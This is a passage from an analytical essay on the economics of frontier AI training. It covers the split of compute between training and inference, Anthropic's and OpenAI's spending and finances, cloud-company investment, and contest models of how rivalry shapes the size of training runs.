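The share is one-half when α and β are equal, and two-thirds when α is 2 and β is 1. The exchange rates that Villalobos and Atkinson considered typical give shares from one-third to two-thirds.

The price of compute doesn't appear in this formula, so cheaper compute should enlarge training and inference in the same proportion as long as the exchange rate stays the same. A new technique that makes longer thinking more effective can lower training's share, but only once. For example, a drop from two-thirds to a half would shrink the training run by a quarter, and falling chip prices would make up for that in less than a year.

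Epoch AI notes three limits to the formula: developers can't predict demand perfectly, compute used later is cheaper than compute used upfront, and inference could dominate once developers have used up every technique for reducing it. The formula also covers only one model's training and use, and leaves out experiments. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) adds the environmental objection that moving compute from one stage to another doesn't necessarily reduce the total.

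### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend it on

Anthropic disclosed its compute costs in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to list its shares. The table uses the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The figures for free access and research are the outlet's own estimates.

| Anthropic's compute costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
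|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% | |

The share of Anthropic's spending that went to serving customers thus fell, whereas Ord's argument about inference would suggest a rise. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period and Anthropic had made its models cheaper to run, so the fall doesn't mean that customers used them less.

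A shortage of chips also held down the serving share. In the filing, Anthropic describes an environment "where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It had ordered most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so supply couldn't keep up with a sudden rise in demand. Anthropic still used most of its compute for research and training, so it evidently thought that work was worth disappointing some customers.

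Anthropic's compute costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), about $5 billion of this was for short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones. *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (CNN Chile, 2026) reports that Anthropic manages all its capacity as one pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive.

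When a developer uses one pool of compute for training, experiments and serving customers, the true cost of a training run is the price of the most expensive compute it could do without if it cancelled the run. For Anthropic, that was probably short-term compute, so training may have become more expensive in 2026 even if the company's long-term contracts were getting cheaper.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024. But OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, so the amount used for research and training at least doubled. Even if research and training had used all of OpenAI's compute in 2024, half of a fleet four times as large would be twice as much.

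### Why estimates for the whole industry are higher

The consulting firm Deloitte puts inference at about two-thirds of AI computing across the industry. That is far above the 27% of Anthropic's costs that goes to serving paying customers, but both figures can be right because they measure different things.

Inference can take up a much larger share of all AI compute than of the leading developers' compute. Banks, hospitals and software companies run models but rarely train large ones, and the leading developers don't yet use most AI compute, as the title of You (2026), *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, indicates. Suppose the leading developers have 30% of all AI compute and use a third of it for inference, while everyone else uses 80% of theirs for inference. Inference is then 66% of the total.

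Inference also includes more than serving customers. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write code, the chips do the same work as they would for a paying customer, but Anthropic counts the cost as research. The same is probably true when a model generates practice attempts for reinforcement learning or training text for a later model. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of its research and training compute goes to running models in these ways, but if we assume half, inference of all kinds would be about 67% of its total compute, close to the industry figure.

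Inference for customers leaves fewer chips for the largest training run, but inference within a developer's own training programme may, as Ord suggests, contribute to the next large run.

### How little goes to the final runs

Most research and training compute doesn't go into training released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three developers spent on final runs, the ones that produced released models, with their total spending on research and training compute.

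| Developer | Period of spending | Research and training compute | Share used for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI also leaves trial runs out of the OpenAI figure, even those meant to prepare for a particular final run. Each percentage covers all of a company's released models, so the largest run's share was smaller.

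MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that published their spending when they listed their shares. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from their FLOP, the likely cost of renting the chips and how fully the chips were used. MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding that model and the rest of its family, the percentage is about 12%. The similarity between the three companies is therefore more convincing than any exact percentage.

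These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because they usually keep their chips busier than experiments do, which involve waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If OpenAI's final runs got twice as many FLOP from each chip-hour as its other work, they would account for about 18% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

Experiments compete with the largest run for far more chips than a simple split between training and inference would suggest. In 2024, OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs by giving up about a ninth of its other research compute, without turning away customers. It didn't, which suggests that it valued more experiments above larger final runs. A company that can copy what others have discovered needs fewer experiments. This might explain why MiniMax's share for final runs is higher, but Z.ai doesn't fit the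 pattern, and three companies are too few to test it.

Cheaper compute could also go into experiments in future. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading developer will use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for generating synthetic data and only about 20% for training runs. Those runs would still get more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024. In such a scenario, a developer that automates its research could give training a smaller share of its compute and still increase the size of its runs.

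### The revenue that training gives up

The cost of keeping chips for research includes the sales a developer could have made with them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. If it could have sold more at the same prices, moving $100 million of compute from research to serving would have brought in about $680 million. Customers were waiting for capacity, so this estimate may be roughly right for a small shift.

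For a larger one, Anthropic would have had to attract more use by cutting its prices, including for customers who were already paying. The revenue from one more dollar of serving is then

average revenue per dollar × (1 − 1 / price elasticity)

At an elasticity of 1.2, roughly OpenRouter's latest figure for tokens, this is only about $1.14. At an elasticity of 2, it is $3.40. A single company may well face an elasticity that high, because a price cut also wins customers from its rivals. If the elasticity is one or less, more serving brings in no extra revenue. The developer then has a reason to use spare chips for training, although flat revenue makes it harder to pay for them.

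Chip rents are a more direct measure of what a company gives up by training on its own chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has agreed to rent is available. If SpaceX instead used those chips for a three-month training run, it would give up more than $9 billion in rent.

But a developer that stopped training would soon lose sales too. Models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Some of those customers would have stayed with an older model if Anthropic had released nothing new, so the 80% overstates how much revenue research added. Still, a company whose products become outdated this quickly can't use its research chips to serve customers for long. It needs new models, though they don't have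 to come from ever-larger training runs.

### Whether serving customers has shrunk the largest run

So far, growth in inference seems to have reduced the share of compute available for the largest training runs without making those runs smaller. At OpenAI, serving customers could have cut the share for research and training by at most half between 2024 and 2025, while total compute quadrupled. At Anthropic, the share of compute used to serve customers fell.

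GPT-5's smaller training run doesn't contradict this, because new training methods explain it better than customer demand does. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's total compute was growing faster than its training runs, which left room for growth in run size to "come back with a vengeance". This apparently happened with GPT-6 Astra.

The most suggestive case on the other side is SpaceX, whose AI business trained Grok 4, the largest run known as of July 2026, and now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX evidently values that rent more than any other use of those chips, including a larger run of its own. However, its customers may use the chips for their own largest runs, so SpaceX's decision doesn't show that the industry's largest run has shrunk.

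Serving customers could limit training runs much more if developers' total compute grew more slowly. If total compute quadruples each year, the share used for research and training would have to fall from 50% to about 12% in a single year for research and training to gain no compute. If budgets stopped growing and only cheaper chips added capacity, a fall to 34% would have the same effect.

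## Whether the developers can keep paying

With a fixed budget, the amount of compute a developer can buy is inversely proportional to its price, which is an elasticity of exactly one. A limit on money alone therefore can't stop the largest run from growing while compute gets cheaper. When the price falls by 30%, the same money buys 43% more FLOP. A developer that also cut its spending by 20% would still get a run 14% larger, and it would have to cut spending by the full 30% to keep the run the same size.

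It would also have to keep cutting prices, because the table is based on the assumption that performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year. At that rate, the price of a given amount of performance falls by about a third each year.

| Yearly change in spending on the largest run | Yearly growth in its size | Time until it is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 3.4-fold | 5 times | 1.4 years |
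| Doubles | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Stays the same | 1.5 times | 5.8 years |
| Falls by 20% | 1.2 times | 13 years |
| Falls by a third | None | Never |
| Halves | Shrinks by a quarter | Never |

The first row is roughly the trend since 2020. Growth would slow to the rate in the third row if developers held their budgets flat. For growth to end, spending would have to fall to 67% of its present level after one year, 45% after two and 30% after three.

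### What OpenAI earns and spends

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, attributes the stall largely to the weak reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Annualised revenue combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it is a rate, not money already received. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI no cumple su meta de ingresos del cuarto trimestre* (2026).

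Reports in late September had put the annualised figure near $70 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) says the difference came from partners' gross revenue. The higher figure apparently included everything customers paid to companies that resell OpenAI's models, before those companies took their share. In October, OpenAI told investors that it had reached $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). By the end of November, it had made no progress towards $70 billion.

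OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, and $40 billion more in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the 2026 figure is roughly 80% above an earlier one. Revenue for 2026 should be about $35 billion, so total spending would be about $80 billion, and customers would pay for less than half of it.

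The 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion, a target that CNA (2026) reports. If annualised revenue climbed steadily from its present level, it would have to reach about $190 billion by the end of 2027 for the year's revenue to total $105 billion.

If revenue instead stays at $50 billion and OpenAI still burns only $40 billion, it could spend $90 billion in 2027, about 12% more than in 2026. If chip prices followed their recent trend and the same share of spending went to compute, that would buy two-thirds more computing. Spending would have to fall to about $54 billion, close to OpenAI's revenue, for its computing not to grow. For that to happen, investors would have to stop funding OpenAI, and it would have to leave its savings untouched.

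OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If all of that is cash, it would cover about three years of losses at the planned rate. But if OpenAI spent as much as planned in 2027 and revenue stayed at $50 billion, it would lose about $95 billion that year, and at that rate the money would last about sixteen months.

The longer plan requires much more outside money. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation in which OpenAI projected $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and a cumulative cash burn of $278 billion. In February it had given investors a figure of about $600 billion for spending, though the two figures may not cover the same things. More than $230 billion of the projected cash burn would come after this year, so OpenAI would need to raise at least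 $100 billion beyond what it has now. It has already committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

Raising that money became harder in the autumn. OpenAI lowered its goal from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. The $10 billion reduction is less than three months of OpenAI's cash burn, so it matters more as a sign of investor sentiment than as a shortfall in the 2027 budget.

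### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's revenue covers almost all of its current operating costs. Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The Tribune reports that the third quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, and that without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months, $94.3 billion is an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's own valuation went up.

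Anthropic would hardly have had to cut its computing if investors had withdrawn in 2026, but they put in more money instead. On 19 November it listed its shares in the largest public offering on record, which raised $81.3 billion, all but about $2 billion of it for the company. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares. Anthropic expected to receive $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

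Anthropic's difficulty is how much computing it has promised to buy. Before the listing, estimates of its computing deals were around $800 billion. One of these, MarketWatch's $807 billion, mixed firm commitments with potential spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The $900.9 billion excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips.

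The $70.7 billion due in the first year is manageable, since it is about Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Payments before December 2030 total about $447.5 billion, which leaves almost $120 billion a year after the first. If compute took 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to make those payments, three times its recent pace.

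Tripling over a few years is modest for Anthropic, whose revenue grew about twelvefold in the past year. But growth is slowing, with revenue up 47% in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, chief executive Dario Amodei said early in 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if it misjudged growth by a single year, or if revenue grew fivefold a year when it had planned for tenfold.

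### The cloud companies and the fall in AI shares

Developers rent much of their computing from a few large cloud companies, so they also depend on what those companies can afford to build. ICICI Bank forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will make $729 billion of capital investments in 2026 and $1.069 trillion in 2027. The 2027 total would be 104% of the cash their businesses generate that year, compared with 45% from 2022 to 2025. NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026) reports this forecast and adds that the companies had already borrowed $220 billion in 2026. The forecast is not the companies' own guidance, but The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) also reported in July that Wall Street forecasts for 2027 could exceed $1 trillion.

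The bank expects investment to grow almost not at all after 2027, reaching only $1.213 trillion in 2030. That is close to the fixed budget in the table. If the companies kept spending the same proportion on chips, and performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the computing power they bought would grow about 1.55-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for newly sold AI chips at present. The supply of computing would keep expanding, but far too slowly for every developer to enlarge its runs fivefold a year.

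Lenders showed some reluctance as early as July. Investors showed unusually little enthusiasm for a $25 billion Amazon bond, and the ratings agency S&P lowered Oracle to its lowest investment-grade rating, according to Los Angeles Times' *Big Tech piles on $350 billion in debt* (2026). The large companies could still raise money in the autumn. ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) counts more than $131 billion of debt and share sales that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle announced within a week, including an $80 billion credit line for Amazon. Microsoft sold bonds for the first time since 2017. Oracle sold $10 billion of debt, although it had said in June that it would issue no more that year.

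Smaller cloud companies had much more trouble raising money. The head of Nebius, one of these companies, called some sources of capital "temporarily closed", and bonds its competitor CoreWeave issued in September were trading at 67 cents on the dollar by November. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* concludes that capital has replaced equipment and energy as the main obstacle to building data centres. But small buyers' lack of capital may help the largest training run. If they order fewer chips, a developer with plenty of cash can buy more or pay less, and chip rents did fall in November.

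Share prices also fell during the trouble in credit markets. By 30 October, the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record close of 6 October. The Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4% on 5 November, and the wider market fell again on the day Anthropic listed. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reported that South Korea's main share index dropped 5.2% and Japan's 2.7% when the Wall Street Journal published OpenAI's November revenue. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, told The Business Times that Wall Street's fall in October and November reflected fear that AI would not bring in the expected revenue.

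Lower share prices do little direct damage to a developer's budget. OpenAI gives new investors about 1.6% of the company if it sells $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If its valuation halved, it would have to sell about 3.2% to raise the same amount. The more serious danger is that investors might refuse to buy at any price OpenAI would accept.

### Why chips may stay available after revenue disappoints

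A developer can't easily cut its spending on computing when revenue falls short, because many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the chips. A confidential version of Anthropic's filing, which Reuters saw in September, put the company's planned spending at $518 billion at least. About 80% of that couldn't be cancelled or was payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it agreed to, it has to pay Google the difference.

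Such contracts can make a larger training run more likely. Suppose a developer has contracts for $10 billion of compute a year and expects customers to use half of it. If customers use only $3 billion worth, the developer still owes $10 billion and has $7 billion worth left for research and training instead of $5 billion. Training on the spare chips costs the developer only the rent it could otherwise get for them, which is low if many other companies also have chips to spare.

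A contract for a minimum payment also fixes part of a developer's budget. If Google lowered its prices, Anthropic's minimum payment would buy more FLOP. But under an equipment lease, the developer keeps paying the agreed sum for the same machines while competitors buy cheaper ones. Anthropic has about $161 billion of such leases connected with Broadcom, which supplies chips that Google designed. A developer tied to leases may be slow to enlarge its runs when market prices fall, even if its demand responds strongly to the price it pays.

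If a developer runs out of money, someone else can still use the chips. Broadcom has guaranteed part of a $63 billion deal in which a new company buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) explains that if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would cover the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $10 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. The new owner could then offer computing very cheaply. However, fewer companies can use Google's specialised chips than Nvidia's, so the buyer might well be Google or another large developer.

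These protections are weaker than the totals suggest. Short-term contracts made up about half of Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter, and it could let those lapse within months. On 90 days' notice, it can also largely cancel agreements with SpaceX's AI business that were then worth up to $84.5 billion. Most of the non-cancellable contracts are for capacity that suppliers have not yet delivered, and a supplier that doubts its customer can pay may agree to build less.

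OpenAI and its partner Oracle planned to add nearly a gigawatt to the 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Abilene, Texas, the main site of OpenAI's Stargate project, and had secured the financing. They abandoned the expansion after OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts changed, according to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026). A larger site would have made it easier to use more chips in one training run. But OpenAI's total spending plan had risen by July, and the company later trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run yet. The decision shows that finances can shrink a building plan, but there is no sign that it made a training run smaller.

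### How soon money could limit the largest run

People who expect money to run short can point to OpenAI's flat revenue and smaller funding round, the closed credit markets for small cloud companies, and American companies' spending on tokens, which had nearly stopped growing by October. But investors gave Anthropic more than $100 billion while the market was falling. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion of it.

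OpenAI's stall may also be weak evidence about demand for AI in general. Its sales surged when GPT-6 came out, and customers seem to have been less impressed by GPT-6.2. Freedom Bunker describes a Wall Street Journal chart in which OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s. Some of the growth OpenAI expected probably went to Anthropic.

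The largest run is also cheap compared with the money these companies have. At the price used earlier, $280 million for 10^26 FLOP, the largest run known in July would cost about $1.4 billion, and a run ten times larger would cost $14 billion. Both companies could pay for the larger run several times over. Final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, so a developer short of money could keep paying for its largest run for some time by cutting experiments.

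A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop the largest training run from growing in 2027. It could from 2028, if OpenAI's revenue stayed flat and investors refused to cover its losses, or if Anthropic's revenue grew much less than it needs to meet its spending commitments. A slowdown is much more likely than a stop and could begin sooner, because spending on runs can't keep more than tripling each year if revenue and the cloud companies' investment grow much more slowly.

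Slower growth in training runs would probably also slow the models' improvement. Epoch AI's capabilities index has gained 14 points a year, and estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues imply that larger runs supplied about three-quarters of that gain, if the best models' compute grew fivefold a year. On a fixed budget, better methods would still add about 3.5 points a year, but cheaper chips would add only 2.6, for a total of about 6. The total would be nearly 9 using the flatter slope from Meta's Llama models, which attributes less of the past gain to compute. Both totals assume that methods keep improving at the same rate, which is optimistic because finding better methods takes experiments that need compute.

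Slower improvement in models could reduce revenue. OpenAI's sales rose after a release that users liked and stalled after one they found disappointing. If customers raise their spending mainly when models clearly improve, a developer that slows its training to save money may have less to spend on the next run.

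## Whether rivalry keeps training budgets up

A developer might pay for a larger run that earns little to avoid losing customers to a rival with a better model. Suppose a run costs $1.5 billion and brings in only $1 billion of extra profit. It is still worth paying for if the developer would otherwise lose $5 billion of the profit it already makes. If every rival reasons the same way, they may all spend more and end up with the same customers as before.

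### How executives describe the risk

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in September 2025 that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but thought investing too little was the greater risk. Both companies can use spare data centres for their other products, so overspending is less dangerous for them than for a company that sells only AI.

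Dario Amodei of Anthropic told investors on 13 November 2026 that with too little computing, the company can't serve customers or invent new technology, and that with too much, "you can financially overextend yourself" (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*).

Anthropic also gives rivalry as a reason to spend on research in its prospectus. According to thezvi, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", and it claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for a future stage at which AI agents could build and train models themselves. Anthropic had a reason to present this research as essential, because it was asking investors for money. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking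 them "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

Developers react to each other. When Google's Gemini 3 impressed users in late 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" and paused work on advertising, shopping and health products to improve ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to keep up with GPT-6 Astra, although Amodei had called for a slower pace. These episodes show that rivals change their priorities and release plans in response to each other, but they are weaker evidence that rivals also pay for larger training runs.

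### A contest for a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model of such a contest in 1980. Several rivals spend money to win a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y expects to gain

V × x / (x + Y) − x

It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × Y / (x + Y)^2 = 1. If there are n equal rivals, Y is (n − 1) × x, and each spends

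x = (n − 1) × V / n^2

Suppose four developers each spend $75 billion competing for a prize of $400 billion, a round number chosen for illustration. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, which is worth $100 billion, so each expects to come out $25 billion ahead.

The price of compute doesn't appear in the formula. If the price halves, each developer still spends $75 billion, buys twice as much compute, and has the same chance of winning as before. A developer that kept its old amount of compute would save $37.5 billion, but its chance of winning would drop to one in seven, so it would expect to gain about $20 billion instead of $25 billion.

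Rivalry of this kind therefore gives a price elasticity of one, the same as a fixed budget. It would make runs grow as fast as compute gets cheaper, but it can't explain why the cost of training grew 3.5-fold a year. In the model, spending on training rises only if the prize grows or the contest itself changes.

Company valuations give a rough idea of how fast the expected prize has grown. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in September 2025, ten times as much as in early 2024 (Weber and Renbarger, 2025, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*), and about $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026 (Business Today, *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*). Its valuation grew more than fivefold a year over the whole period, but part of that growth reflects its rise from a minor competitor. OpenAI's valuation grew about 2.4-fold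 a year, from $300 billion in its March 2025 funding round to the $1.25 trillion it sought in November 2026. A growing prize could account for much of the growth in spending.

The expected prize can also shrink quickly. Saini and Wang report that some investors' valuation of Anthropic fell from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. But if budgets followed the prize and chips kept improving at the recent rate, the prize would have to shrink by about a third every year to stop training runs from growing.

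Rivals also spend less when money has less effect on who wins. In a common extension of the model, each rival's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power r, and each spends r times as much as in the basic model. If r is 0.5, a developer that spends twice as much as its only rival has a 59% chance of winning, compared with 67% in the basic model. Each of the four developers then spends $37.5 billion, half as much as in the basic model. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, so the size of the final run may matter less than a developer's total research effort. If so, rivalry could keep research budgets high while the largest run gets a smaller share of them.

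### Fewer rivals can mean larger runs

In the model, when a rival leaves, total spending falls but each remaining rival spends more, as long as at least two remain.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | All spend together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $44 billion | $350 billion |
| 4 | $75 billion | $300 billion |
| 3 | $89 billion | $267 billion |
| 2 | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing |

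The prize is $400 billion in every row. With fewer competitors, each developer has a better chance of winning and more reason to spend. The largest run depends on one developer's budget, so it could grow faster as weaker developers drop out. The last row covers only spending to beat rivals, and a sole remaining developer would still train larger models if customers paid enough for the improvement.

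Weber and Renbarger named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the five main contenders in September 2025. All five were still developing AI late in 2026. But xAI's owner, SpaceX, agreed to rent computing to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company that expected the winner to take everything would be unwise to supply a leading rival with chips.

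### How imitation shrinks the prize

The prize depends partly on how long the winner stays ahead. Suppose the best model earns its developer an extra $100 billion in profit a year until others match it. If matching it takes a year, the prize is $100 billion and each of four developers spends about $19 billion. If it takes three months, the prize is $25 billion and each spends $4.7 billion.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. That estimate is now a year old, and the gap may be wider on long tasks, which tests measure poorly. But if leads are this short, a developer can't gain very much from being first with any single training run.

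When leads are short, developers also have more contests to enter. If a new $25 billion prize were offered every three months, each developer would still spend about $19 billion a year, split across four runs. It would use as much compute per year as with one annual contest, but its largest run would be a quarter of the size.

Cheaper compute may reduce the prize by making imitation easier, because developers who are catching up can afford more of it. If each 1% fall in price reduced the prize by 0.3%, the elasticity would be 0.7. Cheaper compute could also make AI useful for more work, and if the prize rose by 0.3% instead, the elasticity would be 1.3. The contest model can't determine which effect is larger, because it takes the prize as given.

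A Wall Street Journal column reprinted by Hindustan Times in October 2026 argues that prices are about to collapse. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models cost $1 to $2 per million input tokens, while comparable Chinese open-weight models cost 6 to 12 cents. The column also puts American developers' market share at 30%, down from 70% a year earlier. These figures seem to be shares of tokens on OpenRouter, where all open-weight models together received only 26% of spending in late September. The column cites Stanford researchers who found that a small model running on a local computer could answer 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning questions. Developers may therefore already have little to gain from routine work, which would leave them competing for harder tasks.

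The column calls the industry's spending "a game of chicken", in which companies keep building until prices collapse. This rivalry could keep budgets high for longer than the returns justify, but it would make the eventual cut more abrupt.

### Whether the winner takes everything

The belief that one company will win everything matters because it makes the prize enormous. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argues that Anthropic's listing makes sense only if the company is about to win a race to superintelligence. In the basic model with four rivals, each expects to keep a sixteenth of the prize after its own spending. Anthropic's $1.8 trillion valuation would then imply a prize of about $29 trillion. A less extreme explanation is that investors expect several companies to make large profits and to spend less of them competing with each other than the model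 predicts.

Market shares so far fit the less extreme explanation. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%. OpenAI retook the lead in business spending after GPT-6 came out in 2026, then lost it to Anthropic again. Even in second place, OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

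Many of Anthropic's large customers can switch because they have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so losing one could matter a great deal. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. In October, after Opus 5.5 came out, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion to $81 billion, while OpenAI's was roughly flat. Some of that increase probably came from new use, but the timing suggests that a better model attracts customers quickly.

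When customers can easily switch between models, a developer gains more from having the best model but keeps less of that gain once a rival overtakes it. Easy switching therefore encourages frequent spending on new models more than a single enormous training run.

The contest formula also applies if developers divide the profits in proportion to their spending, and each would spend the same amount as if a single winner took everything. But they compete only for profits that could go to someone else. If each of the four developers could count on $50 billion from loyal customers, only $200 billion of the $400 billion would be open to competition, and each would spend $37.5 billion.

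### When rivals give up

Past shares are weak evidence about a future in which AI improves itself and one developer's lead keeps growing. In Anthropic's video for investors (transcribed in Willison 2026), co-founder Tom Brown calls the gains from algorithmic progress "compute multipliers" and says that they build on each other and that Claude will eventually discover them by itself.

If every developer finds a multiplier that makes its compute go four times as far, the contest stays even, and runs use as many FLOP as before. But if only one developer has the multiplier, budgets can fall. Two evenly matched rivals competing for a $400 billion prize would each spend $100 billion. If one of them gets four times as much effective compute per dollar, its rival has less to gain from spending, and the leader needs to spend less to stay ahead. Each then spends $64 billion, and the leader has an 80%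 chance of winning. A lasting private lead could thus reduce both budgets by more than a third.

In economists' models of patent races, spending can drop further. In a 1983 model by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, a firm that falls slightly behind may give up at once. Suppose two developers need the same breakthrough and the leader has less work left. If the follower speeds up, the leader can speed up too and still finish first. The follower expects to spend money and win nothing, so it stops, and the leader can then work at the pace it would choose without a rival. But if the follower can leap ahead with a discovery, it has a reason to stay in the race.

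The lead has changed hands repeatedly, so leading developers that fall behind seem more likely to try to retake it than to give up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead in June but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for expansion. Developers could also agree to spend less, but Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would back a pause only if other leading developers in several countries stopped too.

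### Rivalry between states

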